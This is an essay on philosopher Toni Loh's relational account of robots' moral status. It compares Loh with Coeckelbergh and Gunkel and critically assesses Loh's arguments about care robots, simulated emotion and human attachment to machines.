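# Toni (formerly Janina) Loh's relational account of the moral status of robots

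## Moral status, robots and the relational turn

Toni Loh is a German philosopher of technology who argues that consciousness, autonomy and responsibility arise between beings that interact, and that people should not treat them as private attributes when deciding which beings count morally. Loh developed this view mainly in writing about robots. It belongs to a wider movement in robot ethics, the relational turn, which the philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel have led since about 2010. Their central proposal is to ask how people relate to a being instead of what the being is. The practical question is whether people could ever owe anything to a machine, and how they would find out.

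Loh was born Janina Sombetzki in Witten in 1984. According to ZKM's *Janina Loh*, a short biography from an art and media centre in Karlsruhe, they wrote a doctorate on responsibility and moved via Kiel to the University of Vienna, where they were a postdoctoral researcher in the philosophy of technology and media from 2016 to 2021. Loh and Coeckelbergh, the professor in that field at Vienna, edited *Feminist Philosophy of Technology* (2019). Loh also published *Roboterethik*, a German introduction to robot ethics, in 2019. Both books appeared under the name Janina Loh. Loh now goes by Toni, and phil.cologne's *About Toni Loh*, a speaker's page from a philosophy festival, lists "they/them" among their pronouns and dates their professorship of applied ethics at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University to October 2024. Their textbook *Feministische Technikphilosophie* (Feminist Philosophy of Technology)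 appeared in 2025.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of value

A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. A dog is the usual example, since kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, whatever its owner thinks. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly, such as a neighbour who breaks a promise to feed the cat. A moral patient is a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly, such as a newborn baby, who cannot yet do wrong itself. Most adults are both agents and patients.

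In *Roboterethik*, Loh (2019) combines the distinction between moral agents and moral patients, taken from the philosophers of information Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, with a distinction between two kinds of value. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, as most people think a friend's life is, and instrumental value if it is valuable for the sake of something else, like a bus ticket. In Loh's scheme, moral agents are candidates for intrinsic value, while moral patients may have value of either kind. Loh counts houses, cars and smartphones among the objects of moral action. There are right and wrong ways to treat a borrowed car, for example, though the person wronged is the owner. A robot could therefore be a moral patient in Loh's broad sense and still have no moral status. Philosophers dispute whether a robot could ever have moral status.

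Loh defines a robot as an electromechanical machine with a body of its own, at least one processor, sensors that gather information about the world, and effectors that turn signals into movement. Its behaviour must be autonomous, or at least look autonomous, and it must be able to act physically on its surroundings. Chatbots and ordinary computers fall outside the definition, in a grey area that Loh thinks philosophers of technology ought to explore. Social robots are robots that work close to people. Loh and the philosopher Wulf Loh give these examples in their edited collection *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (Loh and Loh 2023): a machine called Paul that guides customers round an electronics shop, the care robot Care-O-bot, the entertainment robot Pepper, and sex robots.

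Some academic philosophers in Germany have told robot ethicists that their field is not a proper branch of ethics, because ethics deals with human action. Loh answers that even if robots cannot act morally, they still need a place in the moral universe. People ascribe value, and in some cases rights, to animals, plants and whole ecosystems without supposing that these act morally. In *Roboterethik*, Loh accordingly asks whether robots are moral agents, then whether they are moral patients, and then discusses what Loh calls inclusive approaches, which question the distinction itself. This order roughly follows that of Gunkel's book *The Machine Question* (2012).

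### The properties approach

Most people who ask whether some being has moral status go looking for a feature of that being. Coeckelbergh named this procedure the properties approach in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, set it out as an argument in three steps:

1. Property P suffices for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
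3. So entity E has moral status S.

If P is the ability to suffer and E is a dog, the first step is that any being able to suffer has a claim on people to take its suffering into account, and the second is that a dog can suffer. It follows that people must take the dog's suffering into account. The argument doesn't depend on who owns the dog or whether anybody is fond of it, so it protects strays as well as pets, which is a large part of its appeal.

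As stated, the argument can only show that a being has moral status. To show that a robot lacks it, one must add that P is also necessary, so that a being unable to suffer has no moral status. Many people who dismiss the idea of moral status for machines assume this extra premise. In his own chapter of *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, Gunkel points out that their opponents reason the same way. One side holds that robots lack the qualifying property and always will, and the other that robots have it or soon will, but neither asks whether moral status should depend on a property.

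Coeckelbergh acknowledges that this approach has done a lot of good. Western culture used it to argue for the emancipation of slaves and women, and for better treatment of some animals. In the classic dispute in animal ethics, Peter Singer and Tom Regan both use this form of argument but disagree about P. Singer thinks the property that matters is the capacity to suffer, while Regan thinks it is being the "subject of a life", meaning a being with wants, beliefs and feelings whose welfare matters to it.

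### Coeckelbergh: how people come to ascribe status

Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, doubts both premises. He questions how anyone can know that a particular property confers a particular status, since Singer and Regan disagree and there is no "Book of Values" in which to look up the answer. He also questions how anyone can know that an entity has the property, since consciousness and the capacity to suffer are inner states that an outsider can only infer from behaviour. Few people worry about that inference with a dog, but both doubts apply fully to a new kind of machine, and the conclusion can be no more certain than the premises.

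Coeckelbergh thinks a further problem would remain even if philosophers were certain which beings have moral status, and this problem shapes his alternative most. Paro is a care robot in the form of a baby seal, which some elderly people keep as a companion, and Pleo is a robotic toy dinosaur. People who handle these machines stroke them, talk to them as they would to a baby or a pet, and take care not to drop them. Most people would say that robots in general have no moral status, yet owners who know they are holding a machine still stroke it. On the properties approach, this behaviour can only be a mistake. Coeckelbergh objects that calling it a mistake explains nothing and dismisses the experience of people who deal with the robot every day as childish or ignorant. He also objects that it leaves the question to philosophers working away from the homes and hospitals where it comes up.

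He is wary of simply replacing properties with relations, so that a robot's place in a web of social and natural relations would fix its moral status. He has some sympathy with ecological and Marxist thinkers, who have defined beings in something like this way. But he thinks a theory that derives moral status from a being's relations is still a theory about what the being really is, so it faces the same doubts as a theory based on properties. How can anyone be sure which relations hold and what moral weight they carry? What if the person holding the robot does not experience it in those terms?

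He therefore shifts attention from the being that is judged to the people who judge it. People ascribe moral status in a particular language and at a particular point in history, and Coeckelbergh asks what must already be in place before they can do so. He calls these things, in a phrase from the Kantian tradition, the conditions of possibility of moral status ascription. For example, if the people around a nursing-home resident call her Paro robot "he" and "companion" rather than "it" and "the machine", they make it easier to ascribe moral status to the robot. It also matters whether the staff encourage her attachment or frown on it, what kinds of interaction the available technology allows, and which ascriptions the culture's religious background makes easier. Coeckelbergh borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "form of life" for all of this together. Anyone who asks about the robot's moral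 status already belongs to a form of life that inclines them towards an answer.

If this is right, the sceptic's question loses much of its force. The resident already has a relation to the object, and much practical, unspoken knowledge that comes with it, so she is not wondering from a distance what goes on inside it. (After a comment by the philosopher Steve Torrance, Coeckelbergh concedes that his two doubts had demanded a Cartesian certainty that his alternative does not require.) It also follows that an argument alone cannot change a being's moral status. The way people talk, live together and build things has to change too. Coeckelbergh speaks of moral relations as growing because this change is slow and only partly designed.

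He does not infer that robots have moral status. He doubts that relations with robots will ever carry the kind of ethical demand that another person makes, though he allows for moral experiences somewhere between "mere machine" and full other. He also insists that some ascriptions of moral status are better than others, provided one compares them within particular practices rather than ranking them in advance. More recently, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh report, he has put the view in terms of performative language, which brings about what it states, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. On this version, people help to create moral status by repeatedly declaring it within a community that recognises the declaration.

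### Gunkel: the encounter comes first

Gunkel, who teaches at Northern Illinois University, calls the three-step argument a "moral status algorithm" and traces its history. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls of his household, and the question of right and wrong did not arise because they were his property. Only the male head of a household had moral status. Later philosophers replaced that criterion with reason, which in Immanuel Kant's ethics excluded all nonhuman animals, and then with the capacity to suffer. Each criterion seemed adequate in its day, and Gunkel sees no reason to trust the current one more than its predecessors.

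Even if people agreed on a criterion for moral status, they would still have to define it. Researchers have no agreed definition of consciousness, and pain is not much better defined. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined trying to write a program that feels pain and concluded that it could not be done. Dennett argued that nobody has a coherent enough idea of pain to know what to build. It is also hard to detect such a property in others, and Gunkel quotes Loh, who extends this doubt from machines and bats to human beings, writing that "we also don't really know what it is like to be another human."

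In *Robot Rights* (2018) Gunkel also separates two questions that the properties approach blurs. Whether robots can have rights is a question about what they are or might become, while whether they should have rights is a question about what people ought to do. Gunkel draws on David Hume's remark that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, and uses this gap to sort the debate. Many writers let the first answer decide the second, arguing that robots cannot have rights and so should not, or that they can and so should. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson answers yes to "can" but no to "should", arguing that people could build machines to which they would have obligations, but had better not. Kate Darling, who works on the law and ethics of robots, answers no to "can" but yes to "should". She wants protection for some social robots whatever their inner life because,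 as Loh and Loh summarise her argument, people are then more likely to keep up their moral virtues in other dealings. Kant had opposed cruelty to animals on similar grounds.

Gunkel finds none of these combinations satisfactory. Darling's comes closest to detaching "should" from "can", yet it protects the robot for the sake of human character. His own proposal reverses the order of the questions. It draws on Emmanuel Levinas, the twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. If a stranger stumbles against you on a train, you put out an arm or draw back before you know anything about them. For Levinas, the moral relation begins there, with an appeal from another that a person has to answer in some way, and knowledge of who or what the other is comes afterwards. He calls the source of this appeal the "face", but he does not mean a set of features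 that one could check for.

Gunkel concludes that the properties approach has the sequence backwards. People first respond to a being as someone who matters or as something that does not, and then find properties in it that justify their response. In their joint overview, he and Coeckelbergh describe this as deriving "is" from "ought". They give the example of industrial farming, which defines animals as raw material for food and clothing and so makes it hard to meet a pig as a "who". The view of the pig as a "what" then seems a plain fact.

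Levinas reserved the face for human beings, but Gunkel holds that animals, artefacts and robots may also confront people as others. This does not commit him to saying that every robot does. In his later work, including *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he argues that a robot's moral and legal standing should depend on the role it plays in human society, and he attacks the division of the world into persons and things, which requires every robot to be classed as one or the other.

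Coeckelbergh also extends Levinas's ethics to nonhumans, but he leaves open, for each encounter, whether a robot appears as an other. He thinks it is too narrow to consider only the meeting of an "I" and a "you", because language, technology and social habit shape the meeting before it takes place. He also worries that Gunkel's emphasis on the robot's face can become one more exercise in words. He follows Donna Haraway's complaint about Jacques Derrida, who wrote at length about standing naked under the gaze of his cat. Haraway was willing to believe that Derrida knew how to greet the cat each morning, but she regretted that his philosophy included none of this bodily, everyday knowledge. Coeckelbergh wants the same kind of knowledge about robots from the people who live with them.

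## Loh's argument that relations come first

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel start with a person who encounters a robot and ask how that person comes to treat it as something that matters. Loh starts further back and asks how persons and robots come to be separate beings with capacities of their own. Loh came to this question through a job at the University of Kiel, where from 2013 to 2016 they worked on philosophical anthropology, which asks what the essence of the human being is. They soon had difficulties with its classical theories that they could not yet put into words. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn then invited Loh to join a project on responsibility between humans and machines. Loh recounted this on a podcast about machine consciousness in November 2020, and Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published the transcript as *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein* (It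 can be very important that robots feign emotions).

### Exclusive and inclusive approaches

*Roboterethik* mostly surveys other people's theories, starting with those about robots as moral agents or moral patients. In *Rezension*, a review of the book, Lenhart (2020) notes that robots don't count as agents under most of the theories Loh covers, because robots lack autonomy, consciousness, communication or emotion. Robots count as patients under more of the theories, though usually as human tools with very limited rights. Loh applies the theories to the same five robots, including Paro, BlessU-2 (a blessing machine) and iCub (which resembles a child of two to four in looks and abilities).

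Loh calls these theories exclusive approaches because they grant moral standing by a human-centred measure. Some admit certain animals, or even certain plants, but Loh points out that all of them exclude some group, and that this group always includes machines. The traditional theory of responsibility is an example. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), Loh says that this theory requires a responsible person to have autonomy, judgement and the ability to communicate. Loh adds that these abilities come in degrees and that people take years to learn them. On the traditional theory, they still belong to the individual, and whoever lacks them cannot be responsible.

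Inclusive approaches hold that moral capacities arise in the interaction between human and nonhuman beings, and they question the division into moral agents and patients itself. Loh's survey includes the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, who argues for an ethics of kinship that has room for robots, and the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman, who sees humans and nonhumans as continually shaping one another. Loh also draws on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's principle that nobody can say what exists without also taking an ethical position.

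Much of this work belongs to critical posthumanism, a school of thought that questions the picture of the human being inherited from Enlightenment humanism. Posthumanists examine pairs of categories such as man and woman, nature and culture, or subject and object, because they think these pairs have done moral harm. When the podcast's host asked whether Loh wanted to overcome humankind, as the name might suggest, Loh said "please not". Posthumanists disagree about how much of humanism to keep. Rosi Braidotti builds largely on antihumanist ideas, whereas Haraway keeps the idea of responsibility but reworks it.

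Lenhart finds no direct verdict on the inclusive approaches in *Roboterethik*, though she detects a good deal of sympathy. Jascha Bareis (2020), a technology-assessment researcher in Karlsruhe who also reviewed the book, counts Loh among the inclusive thinkers. On the podcast Loh speaks as one. They do so again in a conversation of May 2021 with the psychologist Ralph Sichler, which Loh and Sichler (2022) published as *Das Humane oder Posthumane in der Psychologie?* (The Human or Posthuman in Psychology?). Loh makes the points in conversation and in no fixed order, but one can arrange them as an argument in four steps:

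1. Whoever can grant a being some capacity as its attribute can also deny it that capacity.
2. People can judge a being's essence only from outside, so ethics should start from how beings affect them.
3. Relations precede the beings they relate, and capacities such as consciousness belong to the whole ensemble.
4. To ask whether a robot is a moral agent is already to apply a human measure, so the question has no plain answer.

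### Granting and denying

People usually think of free will, consciousness, intelligence, responsibility and autonomy as things that a being has or lacks. Loh sees a danger in this view. Many times in human history, people have denied that those with a different skin colour or a disability had certain competences, and in doing so have denied that they were fully human. Loh proposes that we stop treating such capacities as attributes, so that nobody can deny them to anyone.

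The history is real, but it supports less than Loh needs. A nineteenth-century university might have turned women away on the ground that they could not reason. The obvious way to refute that belief is to point out that women reason as well as men do, which appeals to a capacity women have whatever the university thinks of them. Coeckelbergh himself credits the properties approach with helping to emancipate slaves and women. Past misuse shows that powerful people misjudge who has a property, often to their own advantage, but not that the property is morally irrelevant.

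Loh could answer that the procedure is at fault whichever property people choose, because those who already count as full members both set the test and decide who passes. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh similarly complain that some groups have had the power to dictate moral standing while others have had no say. This version of the step is stronger, and it is a good reason to distrust any test that favours the people who set it. But people can also deny relations. A slaveholder who was nursed by an enslaved woman as a child could still insist that nothing between them counted as a moral relation. The first step therefore gives anyone who assigns moral standing a reason for caution, but it does not favour relations over properties.

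### Judging from outside

Loh's second step begins from Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat. People cannot put themselves inside another being, so with other humans they assume that whoever looks and behaves roughly like them has similar capacities. This assumption also explains why people are so quick to deny these capacities to beings that look or act differently. Loh thinks that many of the most important concepts about human beings lack empirical proof; for example, nobody who opened up a brain would find free will in it.

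Loh said on the podcast that they therefore prefer to look at things from outside first and ask what those things do to us. They hold, "if anything", the weak AI thesis about machines. In Loh's version, the strong thesis is a claim about being, namely that machines will one day really have capacities such as intelligence. The weak thesis is a claim about knowledge and requires only that a system behave as if it had such capacities. An observer can then interpret a machine's behaviour without making a claim about its essence. Loh said, when asked, that they did not know whether machines could ever experience themselves as alive.

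This is a sensible way to study robots, but it is incomplete as a foundation for ethics because inner states can matter even when we are uncertain about them. A cook who isn't sure whether lobsters feel pain hesitates to boil one because the pain would matter if it were there. If only her impression of the lobster counted, she would have nothing to be unsure about.

Impressions are also subject to the bias that Loh criticizes. A furry robot seal moves most people more than a carp does, although the carp is much more likely to feel something. Loh says only that people should *first* give some weight to how things affect them, so later reflection can correct the impression. A defender of the properties approach could accept that much. To establish more than that, Loh needs a reason to think that there is no private inner fact for the impression to miss, which the third step is meant to supply.

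### Relations before subjects

Loh takes from Haraway the thesis that the relation is the smallest unit of analysis and that beings do not precede their relations. On the usual picture, by contrast, two people exist first and then form a relationship. Loh argues that what people recognise as moral subjects develops out of relations, and that people identify these subjects only in retrospect, when they look back on an event and distinguish those who acted from the objects that were present. Loh calls this view a process ontology, a theory on which reality consists of processes rather than finished things, and readily admits that the idea is older than posthumanism.

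Loh is claiming more than that relationships matter. Someone can believe that humans are social animals and that love is the most important thing in life, and still picture a person who is already complete before entering into love. Loh thinks most theories that value relationships rest on this picture.

Loh draws on several thinkers. The feminist philosopher Sarah Hoagland replaced autonomy with "autokoenony", from the Greek words for self and community, which no single person can possess because it develops only within a community. Hannah Arendt held that action arises from a web of human affairs, and that nobody acts in public alone. Haraway writes "response-ability" with a hyphen to shift attention from a trait to the practice of responding. On the podcast, Loh extends the idea to machines and argues that we can then no longer say that a human or a robot *has* consciousness or *is* responsible.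 These capacities arise only when human and nonhuman beings do something together, and we can ascribe consciousness only to the whole ensemble, not to its parts.

Developmental psychologists would accept some of this. A newborn, as Sichler remarks, cannot yet tell itself from others, and it acquires a sense of self from the people who look after it. But a capacity that comes from a relationship can afterwards belong to one person, as when a child learns to speak from her parents and can then talk to herself when alone. Loh knows that others tend to give the developed self a fixed form, while critical posthumanists regard its boundaries as always slightly in motion. The boundaries look firm because the same pattern keeps recurring, so that a passer-by can say "there goes Loh, walking down the street". But people sometimes shift them radically, for instance by changing their gender or attaching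 a prosthesis.

These examples make a good case for a self with movable boundaries, but they don't show that capacities belong only to ensembles. That claim is more plausible for some capacities than for others. Being responsible means answering to somebody, so it makes sense to look for responsibility between people, and perhaps between people and machines. Consciousness is much harder to treat this way. Suppose a care robot and a nurse help a resident with toothache take her tablets. The three may manage the tablets together, but only the resident is in pain. And if the ensemble itself were conscious, consciousness would be an attribute of the ensemble, and people could again deny it to ensembles of the wrong kind.

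A further gap separates the origin of capacities from the ground of moral status. Suppose that Loh is right about the origin, and add the most common view of why consciousness matters:

1. Consciousness arises only in relations.
2. A being has moral status because it is conscious.
3. So only beings that have stood in relations have moral status.

The second premise is the properties approach. Relations now explain how a being acquired the property, but the property still grounds its moral status. To make relations the ground instead, Loh would have to give up that premise, and the claim about origins gives no reason to do so. The claim about ensembles would, because if no single being is conscious, consciousness cannot settle the moral status of single beings. Loh's case for a relational ground therefore depends on the boldest and least supported part of the third step.

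Silke Panse makes a related objection to Haraway and Braidotti in *There are no extinctions in relations without bodies*. Panse argues that theories which privilege relations over bodies cannot register violence, and that a failure to respect boundaries violates bodies. This objection applies less to Loh, who doesn't want to abolish subjects altogether. When Sichler brought up Antigone, who defied King Creon alone to bury her brother, Loh called such a self-sufficient subject an illusion, but conceded that everyday life sometimes requires the idea of acting subjects. If people may pick out an actor after the event, they may presumably pick out a victim too. They would then need some way to tell whether they had picked the right one, and the best evidence they could have seems to be that she is the one in pain.

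The third step also seems to conflict with the second. Loh warns against speculating about what things essentially are, then says that beings arise from relations, which is a large claim about what things are. Perhaps Loh means only to reject fixed essences, not to offer a new theory of essence. They also hold that any account of what exists has moral implications, so they could recommend a process ontology by arguing that people who believed it would treat one another better. That would be a moral reason to adopt the ontology, but it would not settle whether the ontology is true.

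### Why Loh answers yes and no

When Wendland asked whether robots can act morally, Loh answered "jein", a German blend of yes and no, and admitted that this is a difficulty with inclusive approaches. A plain yes would make Loh an exclusive thinker. Until now only humans have counted as genuine moral agents, so asking whether a robot is one means asking whether it resembles a human in the relevant way. By the same reasoning, a plain no would be just as bad, because it would mean that the robot lacks that resemblance.

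Wendland doubted that anyone could escape the human measure. If people put the question to a robot and it replied, they couldn't tell a true answer from a good imitation. The origin of a concept also may not do the damage Loh fears. People presumably learned what a heart is from humans and the animals they butchered, yet a biologist can discover that an earthworm has several heart-like vessels without treating the worm as a defective human. Loh's best reply is that "moral agent" differs from "heart" because it confers rank. A concept modeled on those at the top will tend to keep them there. This gives people a reason to revise the concept, and perhaps to ask which parts of it reflect human habits and which parts any moral agent would need, but it doesn't make the question unanswerable.

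"Jein" is also a milder answer than the third step implies. If responsibility and moral agency exist only between beings, then no robot or human is a moral agent on its own. Bareis draws this conclusion about responsibility in his review, where he says that inclusive thinkers would in principle deny that a robot can bear it, because they locate it in the interaction. Loh told Sichler that it is fair to ask when a reworked concept has changed too much to deserve its old name, and responsibility that no individual can have may be close to that point.

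### Telling humans and machines apart

Bareis also took part in the podcast, as a guest questioner, and put the most direct challenge to Loh. He suspected that posthumanists care less and less about what a robot is, and that they look at the relations between things and no longer at the things themselves. He asked whether this makes it impossible to draw a qualitative distinction between a human and a machine, and why anyone should want to blur that line.

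Loh agreed that critical posthumanists say less about the essence of things, explaining that people have started wars and discriminated against others on the basis of such claims. But in the conversation with Sichler, Loh dismissed as nonsense the common charge that posthumanists want to throw out all definitions and start afresh. In Loh's view, people may go on distinguishing humans, animals, plants and machines. But because people make these definitions, and the definitions have moral implications, whoever draws a boundary is responsible for it. A new boundary needs defending as much as the old one did, and people may have to discard it too.

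Loh compares the case with gender. In Loh's view, people who care about gender should be free to call themselves women or men, and those who prefer not to should suffer no moral or legal disadvantage. In the society Loh hopes for, it might matter just as little whether someone calls themselves a human, a machine, a plant or an animal. Loh calls this a realistic utopia and hopes to live to see it, perhaps within fifty to seventy years. The comparison is limited because a person can say what gender means to them, whereas today's care robots have no comparable stake in what people call them, so humans nearly always decide how to describe them.

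The reply does answer the charge that Loh wants to abolish the distinction. It is less clear how one would justify drawing the line in one place rather than another. A firefighter who carries a resident out of a burning nursing home and leaves the robot seal behind would say, if asked to justify this, that the resident could suffer and die and the seal could not. This is a claim about what the resident and the seal are. Loh could accept it as a provisional judgement, open to challenge, but could hardly do without it. Loh counts boundaries as bad because they led to discrimination and war, and those are bad largely because of what they do to the people who undergo them.

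Accountability also keeps humans in a special position because, on Loh's account, humans draw the boundaries and so must answer for them. Bareis ends his review by asking whether one can give up the moral difference between humans and robots without relativising human beings and their responsibility. What Loh told Sichler about boundaries suggests that Loh doesn't want to relativise that responsibility but wants people to take on more of it, including responsibility for their own definitions. This demand is attractive but hard to combine with the view that responsibility never belongs to anyone in particular.

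### Loh, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

Loh shares several views with Gunkel, as well as the order of topics in *Roboterethik*. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe their approach as in line with critical posthumanism. They also share Loh's doubt that anyone can know what a being is in itself, and say in Kantian terms that people only have access to how a thing appears to them. Loh holds, much as Coeckelbergh does, that language produces and maintains reality, so people who use a concept without thinking about it support the norms behind it. They also reverse the usual order of explanation in similar ways. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that people respond to a being first and find the properties that justify their response later, while Loh holds that people and things interact first and observers identify the subjects later.

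But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reversal is mainly about how a being gets its moral status, while Loh's is mainly about how there come to be separate beings that could have one. In the case of the nursing-home resident with her robot seal, Coeckelbergh would ask which words and habits lead her to treat it as a companion, and Gunkel would ask whether it confronts her as an other to whom she must respond. Loh would add that the resident who cares for the seal is herself partly a product of the relationship, and that the caring takes place between the two.

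Loh's other work on posthumanist ethics supports this. They compared several critical posthumanist theories for a handbook chapter, and told Sichler that all of them are attempts to understand responsibility, autonomy, self-awareness and judgement as arising between beings, not as traceable to individuals. This goes further than a claim about who ascribes these capacities, because it concerns the capacities themselves.

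Coeckelbergh's view is partly similar to Loh's. In *Robot Rights?* (2010) he describes humans and robots as "relational entities whose identity depends on their relations with other entities". He writes that people who live with intelligent robots do not remain the individuals they were, and so a relational theory of moral consideration eventually needs a relational theory of what exists. He considers two versions of such a theory. In the radical version, the entities that stand in relations have no fixed reality of their own. In the more moderate version, they exist, but we can only explain them, for instance by evolution, and cannot define their essence. Coeckelbergh says that we do not know in the end whether these entities are real or whether their boundaries are fixed, and that we can live and work with appearances. He therefore leaves open whether relations come first, while Loh affirms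 that they do.

Loh's claim that relations come first makes their view more ambitious than Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's, and harder to defend. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh write that moral status depends on how the other stands "in relationship to us and how we decide to respond", so they can take for granted a human "us" that responds. They don't need a theory of whose toothache a toothache is. Loh does, because on Loh's view the person with the toothache is something that people pick out of a relation afterwards. Loh's argument also applies to moral agents as well as moral patients. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh mostly ask how people should treat a robot, but if Loh is right, the people asking that question are not the self-contained agents they think they are.

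## How social robots and AI should be treated

Even if relations do come before the beings they relate, a nurse or an engineer still has to decide what to do with a particular machine. Loh's advice is to judge each robot in the setting where people use it. In the podcast that Wendland and colleagues transcribed, Loh complains that people forget to do this with technology. Nobody who admires an avalanche dog goes on to worry that animals will take over the world. But people see a computer play better chess than any human, and soon they fear exactly that from machines in general. Loh would have them ask about one robot at a time:

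- What is it for, where do people use it, and how far does its autonomy go?
- Under what conditions did people make it?
- Who sets its tasks, and who has authority and power over it?
- Which beings does it discriminate against?
- How does it change the work of the people already employed there?
- What happens to the data it collects?
- How safe are the people and other beings within its reach?

How a robot is made matters because human action is never neutral and so neither are its products, as Loh argued in *Technology is never neutral* (2020), an interview with the Austrian domain registry nic.at. Loh's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, designed by Oliver Bendel, that recognises ladybirds and stops for them. An ordinary model that sucks them up also reflects a choice about insects, though probably nobody noticed making that choice. Loh therefore advises manufacturers to hire as many different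 kinds of people as possible. Loh's one absolute limit is that robots must not discriminate against people, which Loh says some already do. Loh and Loh similarly object that many sex robots confirm gender stereotypes and patriarchal power.

This list of questions is good for anyone deciding whether to buy a robot or how to use it. But the questions cover only what the robot does to others, so answering them all would not settle whether anyone could wrong the robot.

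### The care robot and the mine robot

Loh uses two cases to show how much the setting matters. A care robot may have to help someone take her medicine, wash her or lift her onto the toilet, and it can't do this properly if it frightens or disgusts her. Loh therefore thinks it appropriate for such a robot to make an emotional bond possible, through its design or by behaving in some rudimentary way as if it liked her. The other case, from Kate Darling, is a military robot that searches for mines. Loh thinks a bond with this robot would be disastrous, because it may well blow up one day, and soldiers who had grown fond of it might be too shocked or grief-stricken to do their jobs.

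In both cases Loh judges attachment by whether it helps people do what they are there to do. That is sensible, but it doesn't question the task itself. A care home might use a likeable robot to get residents washed faster with fewer staff, and the robot would be doing its job very well. Loh's questions about power and work are needed to identify this problem. Loh also asks whether a robot should force a patient to take her tablets when she refuses, or call a doctor or her family. The patient's trust in the robot doesn't settle this, and might make it easier to override her.

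The mine robot is a difficult case for Loh's wider view. If moral capacities arise between beings that do things together, a squad and its robot seem to be a good example, since they depend on each other in danger. Yet Loh recommends preventing a bond between them for the sake of the soldiers and their mission. This is a good reason, but it puts human purposes first, much as the exclusive approaches do.

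Some critics object to care robots altogether. In Reinboth's (2026) interview *Pflegeroboter werden uns entmenschlichen* (Care robots will dehumanise us), the ethicist and theologian Stephen Milford argues that these machines will dehumanise others as well as those who need care. One of Reinboth's readers disagreed, saying that living at home with help from a robot and visits from human carers would not be a bad alternative for her. Loh's method suits this disagreement because much depends on whether the visits continue once the robot has arrived.

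### Simulated feelings

On the podcast, Jascha Bareis raised with Loh the objection that social robots deceive people. He said that robots grin, talk about pain and even say they are sad, but only calculate. If a person pretended to love him, he said, he would feel betrayed and hurt. He asked whether people in care homes must be told that the robots looking after them are imitating feelings. Loh and Loh discuss a related complaint by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, that humanised robots deceive people into believing that the machines have mental states and into an "illusion of relationship".

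Loh replied that stage actors also show emotions they probably don't feel, and that audiences value them for it. So feigning emotion isn't always bad, and whether it is bad in a robot depends on the robot and the context. Loh added that simulated emotion can be very important in care, medicine, education and sex, because people could not otherwise engage with the machine.

The comparison with theatre shows that feigned emotion need not wrong anyone, but theatregoers choose to attend and know that the actors are pretending. A resident with severe dementia may not know that Paro, the seal on her lap, is a machine, or may learn it and forget. Paro is used mainly with people like her, so the comparison is weakest for the residents most likely to be given the robot. Paro works better if she believes it is real, but that does not justify the deception, since many lies also work better when they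 are believed.

Loh did not say whether care homes must tell residents what the robot is. There is a fairly strong case for telling those who can understand. Coeckelbergh observes that people stroke Paro while knowing what it is, and if knowledge doesn't destroy the bond, a home loses little by being honest. The question is harder for residents who can no longer follow the explanation, or whom it distresses afresh each time. Staff might reasonably stop volunteering the information to them, but that is a judgement about kindness to someone who can't consent, and the comparison with theatre doesn't help staff make it.

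### When is simulation enough?

Loh's reply rests on the weak AI thesis, on which it is enough for a system to simulate an ability. Loh points out that people already accept "as if" behavior in many dealings with one another. For example, a customer doesn't usually need to know whether a woman at the bakery who seems cheerful really feels that way.

Whether simulated warmth is enough depends on its purpose. A convincing show of it may calm a frightened patient during a wash, but it won't be enough if she wants someone who will miss her when she dies. Imke von Maur, whose chapter Loh and Loh summarise, rejects care robots as a remedy for loneliness on roughly these grounds. Real care includes caring *about* someone, which she thinks robots can't do, and people who rely on robots may stop expecting it from anyone.

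The weak thesis is even less help in deciding what people owe the robot. When an actor pretends to be stabbed on stage, the simulated pain is enough for the play, but it gives the audience no duty to relieve it. Claiming that a robot's simulated pain does create such a duty would require a further argument, and Loh doesn't offer the weak thesis as one. The thesis lets Loh decide how to use a robot without settling questions about its inner life, but those questions may need answers before one can decide whether to hurt it.

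### Attachment without a diagnosis

Loh is much more definite about the people who become attached to robots. In the conversation Loh and Sichler published, Loh says that others describe someone who loves a robot toy or a robotic cuddly animal as having "a screw loose", or as not being in a real relationship. Loh finds this arrogant, but admits that the remark is an everyday observation, not a scientific one. Loh argues that ideas of what is normal usually include an idea of what is good, so it is better to talk to the people concerned before judging.

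On the podcast, Loh described a man in the United States who married his smartphone and a woman in Germany who has a relationship with a model aeroplane. Loh regards the capacity to form such bonds as an ability, not a flaw, and joked that they were missing something by not yet having fallen in love with a robot vacuum cleaner. Loh hopes society will come to value this diversity for its own sake.

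Loh is right that an unusual attachment is not an illness merely because it is unusual. But even if a woman with such an attachment is not ill, we can still ask whether the relationship is good for her, as friends do about ordinary relationships. Loh's questions about power and data can help us judge this, but valuing diversity for its own sake can't, because harmful relationships add to diversity as much as happy ones do.

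### Throwing away a robot seal

Paro is a useful test because almost everyone agrees that it feels nothing, yet many people treat it tenderly. Carers use it with people who withdraw from human company but open up to animals. Suppose a woman with severe dementia has had one for two years. The staff then stop charging it and leave it in a cupboard, and eventually the home throws it away.

If the properties approach takes the capacity to suffer as its test, nobody has wronged Paro, though the staff may well have wronged the woman, who looks for it every afternoon. Once she has died, the home can recycle the seal without doing anything wrong. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2015), Darling suggests that people's moral consideration of robots may depend more on their own feelings than on qualities built into the machines. Her worry about human character would be a reason not to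 smash the seal for fun, but hardly a reason not to recycle it.

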